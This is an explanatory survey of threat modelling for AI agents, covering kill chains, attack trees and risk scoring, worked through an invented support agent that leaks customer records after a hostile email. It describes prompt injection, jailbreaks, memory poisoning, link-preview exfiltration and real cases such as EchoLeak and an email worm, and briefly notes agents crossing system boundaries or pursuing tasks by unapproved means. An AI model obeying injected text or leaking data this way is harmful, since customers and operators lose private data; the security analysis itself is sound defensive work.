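# Attack graphs and kill chains for multi-step attacks on AI agent systems

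## How an AI agent works and where an attacker can reach it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, reading outside content and keeping memory. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and sort email, all of which expose the model to text written by strangers, and any of them could be an attacker. An attack usually takes several steps: hostile text has to get into what the model reads, the model has to act on it, a tool has to reach something valuable, and that thing has to be taken or altered. Security analysts describe these sequences with kill chains, attack trees and attack graphs, which all predate language models. To apply them to an agent, an analyst first needs to know how the agent works.

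### The loop and its parts

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines an agent as software that can interact with its environment, take in information and act on its own towards a goal someone else has set. A language model by itself only turns text into more text, and running it in a loop makes it an agent.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An ordinary program, which Bolin calls a "harness" and which is also commonly called an "orchestrator", wraps around the model. It assembles the model's input text, called the prompt, from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and writes a continuation one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The continuation may include some planning, and it ends with either an answer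 for the user or a request to call a tool, for instance to run a command. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes an answer, and a single user request can take hundreds of tool calls.

The model only writes text requesting actions, such as opening a file or sending an email. The surrounding program carries out these actions with whatever permissions the owner has given it.

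A model's context is everything it can draw on as input at a given moment, and the context window is the maximum size of that input, measured in tokens. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to withstand hostile text, defines the context *c_j* before turn *j* as the system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever built the application), the list of tools, the user's request, and every action and tool result so far. Nothing is removed between turns, so a sentence that arrives with the second tool result is still there when the model chooses its twentieth action. When the window fills up, Codex replaces the history with a summary, and a hostile sentence could presumably survive that too if the summary keeps its gist.

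Text enters an agent's context in several ways, mainly through tools. A search tool returns web pages, a mail tool returns messages, and a database tool returns rows. In retrieval-augmented generation, a separate search system selects passages from a document store and adds them to the prompt, so that the model can use knowledge it did not learn in training. Memory is text that the agent saves in one session and loads in another, so something planted in one session can take effect days later. Larger systems also divide the work among several agents. One of them, or ordinary program code, assigns the subtasks and collects the answers, and each answer then enters another model's context much as a tool result does.

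### Why a model mistakes data for instructions

Confusing data with commands is an old problem in computing. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) groups prompt injection with buffer overflows, in which overlong data ends up running as code, and SQL injection, in which an attacker mixes commands into database entries. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the values to the database separately, so that the database engine cannot treat a value as a command, whatever the value contains.

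Language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that the model has no category for either and only predicts the next token in a sequence. The system prompt, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach the model as tokens.

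Developers try to train models to make this distinction. The items in a Codex prompt carry roles, which Bolin lists from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user and assistant. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026), early models learned to follow instructions but not how to choose among them, while developers now train models to prioritize the application developer over the user and the user over anything a tool returns. This training helps. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attacks OpenAI knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, though this is the company's account of its own product.

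But a ranking of speakers works only as well as the model can tell who is speaking. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge the source of a text largely by how it sounds, even when it is labeled as coming from a different source. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

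*RAISED* explains why an agent would break if its model ignored every instruction that came in through a tool. Tool results often contain instructions the agent needs to finish its task, such as a web form's request for the code it has just sent to the user's inbox. The model therefore has to judge which instructions serve the user's request, and an attacker can try to make a hostile instruction look as if it does.

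*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) proposed the first formal measure of how well a model tells instructions from data. Every model tested did poorly, and the usual remedies (better prompts, further training) either helped little or made the model less useful. Those models are now well out of date, but the problem is still expected to persist. David C thinks it possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, and Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as calling it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

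### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and trust boundaries

Prompt injection means placing an attacker's instructions in text that the model reads. It is direct when the attacker is the system's user. In an example Schneier mentions, somebody got a car dealership's chatbot to sell a car for $1. It is indirect when the instructions arrive in content from elsewhere, such as an email or a web page. David C's example is a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that the recruiter's screening model will approve it. The applicant has no access to the model. An indirect attack requires only what NIST calls resource control, the power to change something that the model will later take in. It often harms the model's own user.

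A jailbreak is input that makes a model do what its developers trained or instructed it to refuse. People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, and experts disagree about how to separate them. An earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy treated jailbreaking as part of direct prompt injection, which Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", called a misclassification. The 2025 edition puts both under a broader heading, "direct prompting attacks". OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* counts only attacks by a third party as prompt injection, which excludes the customer at the car dealership.

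*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) offers the most useful analysis of multi-step attacks. It counts injection as complete once the hostile text is in the context, and it treats jailbreaking as a separate step that overcomes the model's refusal. One message can do both. An attack may also need no jailbreak if it asks for something the model would ordinarily do. This matters for agents because many of them are built to do things like send emails or look up records.

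A trust boundary is a line in a system where information or requests pass between parties that do not trust each other equally. Analysts mark these boundaries on a diagram of how data flows through the system. In the setting that *RAISED* describes, only tool results enter the context from outside the agent's boundary. Lecture slides from UT Austin note that trusted instructions and untrusted data then sit together in a single context. The model has no dependable way to enforce the boundary between them.

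David C compares the result to a "confused deputy", the security term for a component with many privileges that is tricked by someone with few privileges into acting for them. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy. David C thinks language models are "inherently confusable", and that engineers can therefore reduce the risk and limit the damage but cannot remove the flaw.

### The support agent

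An invented company uses an AI agent, the support agent, for customer service. The agent reads customers' emails, queries the customer database, replies by email, and posts notes to a staff chat. The chat program automatically loads images linked in messages. In normal use, a customer emails to ask where her parcel is. The agent looks up her record, replies with a delivery date, and posts a note in the chat if a staff member needs to follow up.

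An attacker writes to the same address. That takes no password and no break-in, since the company wants strangers to write to it. The attack then runs through these steps:

| Label | Step | Where it happens |
|---|---|---|
| E | The attacker's email enters the context | Mail inbox and context window |
| F | The model follows the instructions in the email | Model |
| R | The agent reads other customers' records | Database tool |
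| X1 | The records leave by email | Outgoing mail |
| X2 | The records leave through a link that the chat client loads | Staff chat |

The harm is the disclosure of customer records to someone who has no right to them. Either X1 or X2 is enough.

E is an indirect injection, because the company is the agent's user and the email is material for the agent to work on. The label fits a little loosely, since the company does want customers' emails to influence what the agent does. If a customer writes "Please send my invoice again", the agent should follow that instruction even though it comes from an outsider. This is an everyday example of the difficulty from *RAISED*, because the agent can't do its job if it treats everything in the inbox as data only.

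F covers both attacks that need a jailbreak and attacks that don't. If nobody has told the model to look up only the sender's own record, the attacker is asking for two routine actions, a lookup and a message. If the system prompt forbids the model to look up anyone else's record, the email also has to get the model to break that rule.

At R, the database correctly allows the read, because the agent has permission to read every customer's record. The agent needs that permission to be able to answer every customer. The attacker doesn't have it and uses the agent's instead, which is another case of the confused deputy problem. R takes place entirely inside the company. The records have moved from the database into the model's context, but no outsider has seen them yet.

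X2 is less obvious than X1 because no one has to send anything to an outsider or click on a link. Willison (2024) explains the mechanism. Chat systems such as Slack and Discord fetch any web address that appears in a message to show a title and preview image. If an agent posts a link to the attacker's server with private data in the address, the fetch delivers the data. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that one popular pairing, the open-source assistant OpenClaw used through the messaging app Telegram, was vulnerable to this by default. The staff may never notice because they see only a message in their own chat.

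The support agent is invented, but similar agents exist. Microsoft had publicised a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents. *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that security researchers got complete customer records out of such an agent. *AgentFlayer*, by Zenity Labs, the security firm behind the demonstration, attributes the leak to a design in which any incoming email could trigger the agent. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a summary of the same research, reports that the company's entire customer database was leaked without any employee clicking anything. It adds that Microsoft has fixed the flaw, at least in the sense that the researchers' injection no longer works.

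*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) tests its threat modelling method on a deployment of OpenClaw by a developer who runs a small booking service. The agent answers support email, queries the production database and reports back over Telegram. A malicious customer's email leads the agent to read other customers' data, which can then leak by email or through an image link that Telegram loads.

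### What "the agent was prompt-injected" leaves out

Suppose the company's security team receives a one-line report that the agent was prompt-injected. That line could describe many quite different incidents.

The model may have ignored the email after it entered the context, so that only E took place. The model may have followed the email and written a strange reply that contained nobody's data (E and F). It may have read four thousand records but failed to send them out because the mail system rejected the message. Or the records may be on a stranger's server, in which case the team needs to know whether they left by X1 or X2, because the traces are in different logs and closing one exit leaves the other open. "Prompt-injected" describes only how the attacker got in, so nobody can tell from it whether the company has to notify its customers.

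The same email could also do entirely different damage if sent to a different agent. An agent without database access has no records to give away, and one that can issue refunds might lose money but no data. Van hamme and colleagues say more generally that harm comes only after the model's failure has spread through the application to the things connected to it. OpenAI similarly looks for a source, which is some means of influencing the agent, paired with a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the support agent, the inbox is the source, and outgoing mail and the staff chat are the sinks. This pairing shows that the design is risky, but it shows less about what has to happen between source and sink, which is F and R.

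Brodt and colleagues complain that "prompt injection" has become a catch-all label for attacks on applications built on language models, whatever the attacks go on to do. The three kinds of model add the missing detail in different ways. A kill chain would put E, F, R and the exit into a rough order of typical stages, so that the company could say how far an attack got and compare it with attacks on other systems. An attack tree would start from the disclosure of customer records and work backwards to everything that must happen first, with X1 and X2 as alternatives. An attack graph would map the modelled routes through this company's system, with the permission or setting that each step depends on, such as the agent's right to read every record or the chat client's loading of images.

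## Enabling steps and harmful outcomes

In the attack on the support agent, the harmful outcome is the disclosure of customers' records outside the company, by email (X1) or through the staff chat (X2). Before that, the attacker's email enters the context (E), the model follows its instructions (F) and the agent reads the records (R). These are enabling steps because each makes a later step possible but isn't itself the loss that the company is assessing. Enabling steps and harmful outcomes are harder to separate in other attacks, and where analysts separate them changes the risk scores they calculate.

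### Conditions and goals

Attack graphs describe each step by its preconditions and postconditions. *Graphene* (2023), a paper on generating attack graphs with AI, uses "precondition" to mean a property of the system that must hold for the step to succeed. A postcondition is the step's effect on the state of the system. One step's postcondition may be another's precondition (*Formalizing Attack Scenario Description*, 2025), and these links join separate steps into a path.

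*Safety Graph* (2026), a paper on attacks against industrial control systems, writes an attack as three sets: its preconditions *pre*, the conditions *post⁺* that it adds and the conditions *post⁻* that it removes. Let *P* be the conditions that hold on a machine beforehand. If the attack involves only that machine, it is possible when everything in *pre* is also in *P*, and afterwards the conditions are

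*P′ = (P \ post⁻) ∪ post⁺*

The conditions that hold after a step are those that held before it, minus any the step removed, plus any it created. Step R requires that the model is following the attacker's email and that the agent has permission to read every record. R adds the condition that other customers' records are in the context, and removes nothing. A step that switched off a rule requiring staff to approve refunds would remove a condition.

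An intermediate goal is a condition the attacker wants because a later step needs it, such as having the records in the context. The final goal is the condition at which the path ends. Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, treat a goal as final if nothing in the graph follows from it. *Attack Graph Obfuscation* (2019) instead makes the attacker's goal a separate item in the definition of a graph, so somebody has to choose it. Choosing it explicitly is safer because, if the company's analyst forgot to draw the outgoing mail and the chat, nothing would follow R, and R would count as final under *ATAG*'s rule even though no record had left the company.

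Mantel and Probst (2019) argue that a single attacker goal can have several sensible criteria for success. "Obtain customer records" might mean one record or all of them, and a record might count as obtained when the email containing it is sent or only when the attacker opens that email. The attacker's goal may also differ from the victims' loss. A thief may want to sell customers' addresses for money, but the customers lose their privacy before any sale.

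### A test for harm

A step is a harmful outcome if the attack could stop right after it and someone would still have lost something they are owed, such as money, the secrecy of their data, correct records or a working service. Otherwise, it is only an enabling step.

Time and money spent investigating an attack don't count as a loss here. If they did, a malicious email that the model ignored would be a harmful outcome just because someone had to read the logs.

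For the support agent, the answer at E and F is no. R is closer to a yes, because the agent has looked up people it had no reason to look up, and a strict privacy officer might object to that alone. But the records are still within the systems that handle them every day, and the company can delete the conversation, whereas after X1 it can't get the records back.

### Hard cases

A leaked system prompt usually does no harm by itself, but it shows the attacker which tools the agent has and which rules the next email must get around. Gandhi and colleagues model an automatic email responder this way, with leaked instructions as one of the conditions for leaking data. Yet their database of vulnerabilities also includes an attack that extracts a system prompt, and it lists the effect as a loss of confidentiality. Both can be right, because the harm depends on what the prompt contains. The leak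 may itself harm the company if the prompt includes a password or a secret pricing formula, but not if it only asks for polite replies in English.

A poisoned memory that has not yet had any effect is also an enabling step. For example, an attacker might plant a false note that the owner routinely approves refunds before anyone requests one. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured the planting and the harm separately on a live OpenClaw agent connected to Gmail and the payment service Stripe. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation and outside evidence showed the result, such as an email arriving or Stripe confirming a refund. With Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant of the four models they tested, 87.5% of the attempts to plant false knowledge worked. When the researchers ensured that the false knowledge was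 in place, the agent took the harmful action 60.0% of the time. The whole attack succeeded 44.2% of the time, so counting the planting as the harm would have roughly doubled the reported success rate.

The answer changes if the false note replaced a true one, because the owner has then lost a correct record even if the agent never acts on the false one.

Papers differ on whether credential theft is an enabling step or a harmful outcome. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026), which studies AI agents that probe other people's systems for weaknesses, classes the theft of API keys (secret strings that give a program access to a service) as an intermediate objective. Brodt and colleagues list credential theft as the final action of an attack on the coding tool Cursor. A company that cancels its stolen key before anyone uses it loses only a few minutes. The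 theft of a customer's password is more harmful, because the company has a duty to keep it secret and the customer may use the same one elsewhere.

Analyses differ on where remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on somebody else's machine, falls in an attack. Brodt and colleagues treat it as the most severe final outcome, but add that it "may start a new kill chain". Pasquini and colleagues treat it as the first of five stages. The attacker starts by running code on the worker, the component that carries out the agent's commands, usually inside a sandbox that isolates it from the rest of the computer. By the fifth stage, the attacker controls the operator's own machine and can go on to a conventional attack from there. Three of the twelve tools that Pasquini and colleagues examined had no sandbox, so the first stage led directly to the fifth.

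An attacker's control of a machine is already a loss in some cases but not in others, depending on the machine. If a worker machine holds nothing of value and the operator wipes it after every job, taking it over has not yet harmed anyone. The owner of a personal computer, however, is entitled to sole control of it, so an intruder who takes it over has caused a loss even without opening a file.

The last case is forbidden text that only the person who asked for it sees. Most early attacks on chatbots aimed to produce such text, for instance instructions for building a bomb. Brodt and colleagues consider the security impact limited because such information was generally available elsewhere. By the test, nobody has lost anything when the text appears, and anyone who wants to hurt people with it still has to take further steps. But the text may make those steps much easier if the information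 was not available elsewhere. A developer worried about that could reasonably treat the answer itself as the outcome to assess, because the developer can't observe or prevent what happens afterwards.

### Whose loss, and which system

In several of these cases, what counts as the harmful outcome depends on whose assets the analyst is protecting. If the support agent runs on another firm's software, that vendor doesn't know which databases buyers will connect, so it may assess F, the model obeying a stranger, as the failure. The company that uses the software assesses the disclosure of its customers' records. If the thief then phones a customer's bank and answers the security questions with the leaked details, the bank's analyst will see the disclosure as an enabling step in an attack on the bank.

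The choice of system boundary also affects which step counts as the leak. The support agent posts records to a staff chat that an outside provider probably runs. If the analyst counts the chat as part of the system, the records leave only when the chat client loads the attacker's link. If the system includes only the company's own servers, the records leave as soon as the agent posts the message.

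An analyst has to write down the assets, their owners and the boundary before labeling any step. Van hamme and colleagues, for example, start with a list of assets and derive "impact scenarios" from it, each with a named asset and a concrete harm.

### Why impact belongs at the outcome

Risk scores usually combine likelihood, meaning how probable an event is, with impact, meaning how bad it would be. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, assess a healthcare assistant by rating the steps only for how easy they are. They apply impact once, at the harm that a completed path reaches. The argument for this can be set out in five premises:

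1. The impact of an attack is the loss that it causes.
2. An enabling step causes no loss if the attack stops there.
3. Any impact rating on an enabling step must therefore stand for losses later on the path.
4. The harmful outcomes in the model already carry those losses.
5. A total should count each loss once.

Analysts should therefore assign likelihood to the steps and impact only to the outcomes. Premise 2 restates the test above. Premise 4 is the weakest because it assumes that the model includes every outcome a step can lead to.

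Suppose the attacker's email always enters the context and the model follows its instructions one time in five. When it does, the agent reads the records half the time, and half of those reads lead to disclosure. The probability of disclosure is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. If a disclosure costs $100,000, the expected loss from each attack is $5,000.

Suppose the analyst also gives R an impact of $100,000 because customer data is at stake. R happens with probability 0.1, so this adds $10,000. Giving F the same impact, with its probability of 0.2, adds another $20,000. The total is now $35,000, seven times the correct figure, although the attack hasn't changed. Splitting R into "the agent finds the records" and "the agent opens them" would raise the total further, so drawing the same attack in more detail makes it look worse.

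Nagaraja and Bahsi also point out that one step can lead to several harms. In their healthcare system, an attacker who takes over a user's session might then alter medical advice or leak patient records. Taking over the session is equally difficult in both cases, but the harms differ, so no single impact rating would suit the takeover. If the analyst assigns impact ratings to the outcomes instead, they can estimate the difficulty of the takeover once and use it for both.

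### Steps that open many later paths

Many security teams would object to giving enabling steps an impact of zero, because an attacker with lasting access to a system, or with a stolen database password, can later do many kinds of damage, including some that nobody has thought of. Van hamme and colleagues give some enabling steps their own impact ratings, with High for stolen API keys and weakened security settings and Moderate for a poisoned memory. Gandhi and colleagues estimate the impact of compromising an agent from the number of its interactions with other agents, which is a rough measure of how many attack paths the compromise opens.

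An analyst can work out how important an enabling step is from the outcomes it leads to. Suppose that a thief with the database password would copy the records with probability 0.3 (a loss of $100,000), corrupt them with probability 0.1 ($50,000) and take the service down with probability 0.1 ($20,000). If the password is stolen, the expected loss is $30,000 + $5,000 + $2,000 = $37,000. If the chance of the theft is one in ten, preventing it reduces the expected loss by $3,700, assuming that the thief has no other way to do the same damage. That may be a good reason to protect the password first, but the $3,700 comes entirely from the three outcomes, so adding it to their total would count the same losses twice.

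This method also works better than counting interactions. An agent that exchanges messages with ten weather services has more interactions than one that connects only to the payment system, but the second could lose far more money.

The reply is only as good as the model, though, so premise 4 is a problem for it. Nobody can list everything a thief might do with a password, and losses missing from the model can't be double counted. An analyst can reasonably end the path at the theft and give it an impact score that stands in for whatever comes next, but can't then score those outcomes as well.

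The ratings by Van hamme and colleagues make sense as stand-ins of this kind, but adding them together could count the same harm twice. They rate both the leak of secrets from the developer's workspace and the theft of customer records High. The workspace contains the password to the customer database, so the leak may be serious partly because it could lead to the theft.

A stolen key can also cause a loss directly, such as the bill a thief runs up on a paid service. The analyst should count that bill as a separate harmful outcome.

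### Harm without an attacker

People can lose something they are owed without an attack. Van hamme and colleagues describe a developer who asks an agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid database command but doesn't limit it to unpaid bookings, so the command cancels paid ones too. Customers get cancellation notices, the payment software tries to refund completed purchases, and the revenue reports are wrong.

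The damage here occurs only if the model makes a mistake and the database carries it out. The researchers draw the same kind of tree for this as for an attack, with unexpected model behavior in place of manipulation. Giving the agent a read-only database account would prevent the damage in both cases, but the agent could then no longer cancel bookings.

Their impact ratings for this case are a little odd. They rate database corruption as Moderate if it is accidental and High if it is deliberate, but they give each scenario the highest rating from any cause, so accidental corruption is also scored as High. If an outcome is worse when an attacker causes it, its description is probably too broad. Wrongly cancelled bookings that customers notice within a day are a different loss from invoices that someone has been quietly altering for months, so the two should be separate outcomes.

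The support agent could also disclose records by accident, for example by sending a customer the record of another customer with the same name. The wrong person then has the data, as in X1, but there was no hostile email, so a filter for hostile emails would not prevent this. Restricting each lookup to the record that matches the sender's address would help against both the accident and the attack.

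Pasquini and colleagues claim that a system which limits the damage from a deliberately manipulated agent is "by construction" also robust against accidental failures. This is plausible for controls that limit what the agent can do, but controls that work by recognizing an attacker's text don't protect against accidents, because accidents involve no such text.

In 2026, AI developers reported that some of their agents had crossed system boundaries without any outside attacker prompting them. An attack model that begins with an attacker's entry has no path for such an event, so it effectively gives the event a probability of zero. The analyst can fix this by replacing F with the broader condition that the agent is doing something its owner doesn't want. An agent can meet that condition by following instructions in a hostile email, by making a mistake, or by pursuing its assigned task by means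 that nobody approved. The later steps and the outcomes can stay as they are.

The likelihoods have to change with the cause. An attacker looks for the easiest route and tries again after a failure. For accidents, Van hamme and colleagues leave out the attacker's skill and estimate how often the model errs in the relevant way. Mistakes aren't aimed at anything, so they will seldom produce several consecutive steps towards the same loss. An agent pursuing a task might well produce such a sequence, since it can try one route after another much as an attacker would.

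## Kill chains for attacks on agents

A kill chain lists typical attack stages in rough order, from the first enabling steps to the harmful outcome. The list is generic, so it doesn't show which tools or permissions a particular agent has. Researchers and security companies have proposed at least six kill chains for AI agents. Most borrow from one that analysts at the defense company Lockheed Martin devised for ordinary computer networks.

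### The Lockheed Martin chain

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, were concerned with well-funded groups that spend years breaking into networks to get sensitive information. They objected that the usual way of responding to incidents presupposes that the intruder has already got in. Their chain starts earlier and has seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches the target, for instance by collecting staff email addresses.
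2. Weaponization: the intruder hides malicious code in something that looks harmless, such as a document.
3. Delivery: the document reaches the target, often by email.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, either through a flaw in the software or because somebody opened the wrong file.
5. Installation: the code installs a program that will still be there tomorrow.
6. Command and control: that program contacts the intruder's server and takes orders from it.
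7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what they came to do, such as copying files.

Hutchins and his co-authors claim that an intruder has to complete every stage, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. The defender can also learn from a failed attack. If a mail filter catches the document at delivery, an analyst can still examine it to see what the later stages would have been. MITRE (2012), an American non-profit research organization, recommended reviewing the whole chain this way to find signs that would reveal the intruder next time.

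Blocking any one stage of a kill chain stops an attack only if the attack needs every stage and the defense keeps blocking that one when the intruder tries again. A spy who wants months of access to a network probably needs a program inside it and a way to send that program commands. But somebody who has bought an employee's password can log in and copy files without installing anything.

### ATT&CK and ATLAS

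MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalog of intruders' behavior. Its entries have two levels. A tactic is an intruder's goal, such as staying in the system, and a technique is a way of achieving it, such as scheduling a program to restart every morning. MITRE's ATLAS is a similar catalog for attacks on AI systems.

In both catalogs, an attack can use the tactics in any order, repeat some and leave others out. An analyst could therefore record that the attack on the support agent used indirect prompt injection and data theft without claiming anything about what happened in between. But a list of techniques doesn't show which of them made the others possible.

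The catalogs also don't agree on vocabulary. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, compares ATLAS with NIST's taxonomy and the threat lists of OWASP, a software security non-profit. Damianakis and Psounis found that the schemes share little beyond the split between direct and indirect injection.

### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues adapted the Lockheed Martin kill chain to applications built on language models. They call the hostile input "promptware". The first version of their paper, by Nassi, Schneier and Brodt alone, had five stages. The later version has seven because it adds reconnaissance and a separate stage for command and control, which the first version treated as the most advanced form of persistence.

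Two demonstrations recur in their account. In one, researchers sent a victim a calendar invitation with hostile text in the title. The victim asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, and the assistant later opened the video program Zoom and streamed the victim's camera to the attacker. The other is a worm, Morris II, which gets an email assistant to copy the hostile text and private data into new messages, so that the recipients' assistants read the hostile text in turn.

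*Initial access.* In this stage, the injection puts hostile text in the agent's context. An email that sits in an archive and never comes up in a search has not reached this stage yet, because the agent has not taken in its text. Every attack in this model must go through this stage. The text may also arrive inside an image or a sound recording if the model can process those. A single poisoned document can affect every user whose assistant retrieves it.

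*Privilege escalation* is the paper's term for jailbreaking, so its success depends on how well the model's training and any filters resist it. Attacks that ask only for routine actions can skip this step. The first version of the paper is inconsistent about this, because it also describes a successful jailbreak as the key to persistence, lateral movement and the final goal.

In the *reconnaissance* stage, the model reveals which data, services and tools it can use. This stage comes first in the Lockheed Martin chain because an intruder can learn a good deal about a company's network and staff from outside. Someone who writes to a company's agent usually can't see what the agent is connected to, but the model has its list of tools in its context. In an essay for the website Lawfare, Brodt and his co-authors add that the attack can then continue without the attacker's help, since the model's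 reasoning about its tools supplies what the next steps need.

The essay places reconnaissance after both entry and jailbreaking, although attackers would not need a jailbreak if the model readily lists its tools. Attackers who already know the system can skip reconnaissance. Neither the calendar attack nor the email worm used it, presumably because the researchers knew what a mail or calendar assistant can do.

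An attack reaches the *persistence* stage when the hostile text can affect the model again after the first response. The application must have somewhere to store the text. Brodt and colleagues distinguish two forms. In the first, the text sits in a mailbox or document store and takes effect only if a search retrieves it. Searches tend to return recent and relevant items, so the text has less effect as newer material accumulates. In the second, the text gets into the agent's long-term memory, which the application loads into every conversation whatever the user asks. An attacker who needs only one response, for example to steal a single file, doesn't need persistence.

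An attack reaches the *command and control* stage when the agent repeatedly fetches new instructions from a source the attacker controls. The attacker can then change the goal after the injection, which a fixed message doesn't allow. This stage requires persistence because a language model doesn't keep running between requests. The agent will stop checking for new instructions unless something puts the instruction to check back into the context each time.

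A researcher demonstrated this on ChatGPT in October 2024 by planting a memory that led it to fetch instructions from pages on GitHub, a code-sharing site. An attack on Microsoft Copilot in January 2026 needed to persist only within a single session. The stage is optional, and only those two of the 36 surveyed incidents reached it through the model itself. In some others, the attacker used the agent to run code and then installed conventional malware, which received commands without involving the model.

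*Lateral movement* is the spread of an attack to another application, user or device, and it depends on what the agent is connected to. The email worm spreads by copying itself. The calendar attack used the assistant's broad permissions on the phone to get from the calendar to Zoom. In a third case, an ordinary business process synchronized a customer's support ticket containing hostile text into a company's internal task tracker, where a developer's coding agent later read it. An attack can skip this stage if the first agent already has access to what the attacker wants.

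*Actions on objective.* This is the harmful outcome, such as stolen data, a fraudulent payment or an unlocked door. Brodt and colleagues list three things that limit it: which tools the agent has, what its permissions allow it to do with them, and whether a person must approve its actions. An attack that never gets this far has not achieved the attacker's goal, so initial access and actions on objective are the only two stages that every successful attack must include.

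### EchoLeak on the seven stages

In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers office workers' questions using their email and documents. An attacker could steal data by sending the victim an email, even if the victim never clicked on anything. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) describes the parts of the attack. The email covered many topics, so that Copilot was likely to retrieve it for many different questions. Copilot then put data from its context into the address of an image, and the request for that image carried the data to the attacker through one of Microsoft's own servers. The support agent could lose records in much the same way through its staff chat (X2).

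The attack fits the stages as follows:

| Stage | Effect in EchoLeak | Reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Copilot retrieved the attacker's email while answering a question | Yes |
| Privilege escalation | Copilot used access it already had, but the attack got around a filter on links | Depends on the definition |
| Reconnaissance | The attack took data that was already in Copilot's context | Not needed |
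| Persistence | The email stayed in the mailbox, where a later question could bring it up again | Yes, in the weaker form |
| Command and control | Copilot fetched no new orders | No |
| Lateral movement | Copilot may have combined the email with data from other sources | Depends on the definition |
| Actions on objective | Data left the company | Yes |

Persistence comes before initial access here, because the email was in the mailbox before Copilot read it. Brodt and colleagues describe the support ticket as waiting in the task tracker in the same way until the developer asked for a summary. The attacker needs no extra step to achieve persistence in such cases, because the mailbox or task tracker already stores the message.

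Whether an attack includes lateral movement depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundaries. In the support ticket case, Brodt and colleagues count the coding agent's search of files outside the ticket system as lateral movement. By that standard, EchoLeak also moved laterally if the stolen data came from outside the mailbox. An analyst who treats Copilot and everything it can read as one system would say that EchoLeak involved no lateral movement.

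One analyst could therefore find three stages in EchoLeak and another five, even if they agreed on all the facts. This makes it hard to compare attacks by counting stages. The count is also a poor guide to severity. EchoLeak scored 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale for software flaws, although it used no command and control and needed no reconnaissance.

### Is jailbreaking privilege escalation?

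In ordinary computing, privilege escalation means getting access the system was supposed to deny. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) gives the usual examples. A user of a shared computer exploits a bug to read another user's files (horizontal escalation) or to become the administrator (vertical escalation). On Android phones, an app without permission to see the phone's location may get it from one that has permission, which is the confused deputy problem again.

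A jailbreak doesn't change anyone's access rights, as Brodt and colleagues acknowledge in their paper. They write that a model has no user accounts or administrator in the conventional sense, and they use "privilege" to mean the model's willingness to do things it can do but has learned not to. That definition is coherent, but their Lawfare essay misleadingly compares jailbreaking to an intruder's rise from standard user to administrator. An administrator can change what the system permits, whereas a jailbroken support agent with read-only access to the database still can't delete a record.

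Ji and colleagues define the term differently again. Let *q* be the user's request and *T_q* the minimal set of actions needed to fulfill it. An agent *a* has escalated its privileges if, at any point while it works on *q*, it takes an action *τ_a* such that

*τ_a ∉ T_q*

Actions here are messages to other agents and tool calls, including all the details of each call. The idea comes from the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the access its task requires.

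Suppose nobody has told the support agent to look up only the sender's record, and an attacker's email leads it to read every customer's. This is privilege escalation by Ji and colleagues' definition, because answering one customer doesn't require everyone's records. It is also escalation in the Android sense, with the agent as the confused deputy. There has been no jailbreak, because the model has refused nothing, and the agent's database account has gained no new rights.

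If a user tricks a chatbot without tools into explaining how to build a bomb, this is a clear jailbreak and therefore counts as privilege escalation in the promptware chain. It doesn't count under the other definition, because the chatbot has called no tool and sent no message to another agent. Each definition therefore covers cases that the other leaves out.

The definition by Ji and colleagues is closer to what a company with an agent needs to know, but it is hard to apply. They admit that *T_q* comes from an imagined oracle and that defenders often don't know it in advance. There may also be several equally good ways to fulfill a request, and then no single set is minimal. Under the definition, an agent that runs one unnecessary web search has escalated its privileges, although Ji and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that agents exceed their task only when an attacker prompts them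 to. The definition also becomes unclear when the user is the attacker, because the harmful action may be what the request calls for.

McHugh distinguishes "alignment bypass", which defeats a model's refusal, from "capability abuse", which gets an agent to use permissions it already has. An attack can involve either, both or neither, and McHugh classes EchoLeak as mainly capability abuse. The promptware chain has no separate stage for capability abuse. Some of it falls under lateral movement, as when the calendar attack used the assistant's permissions to open Zoom, and some under actions on objective.

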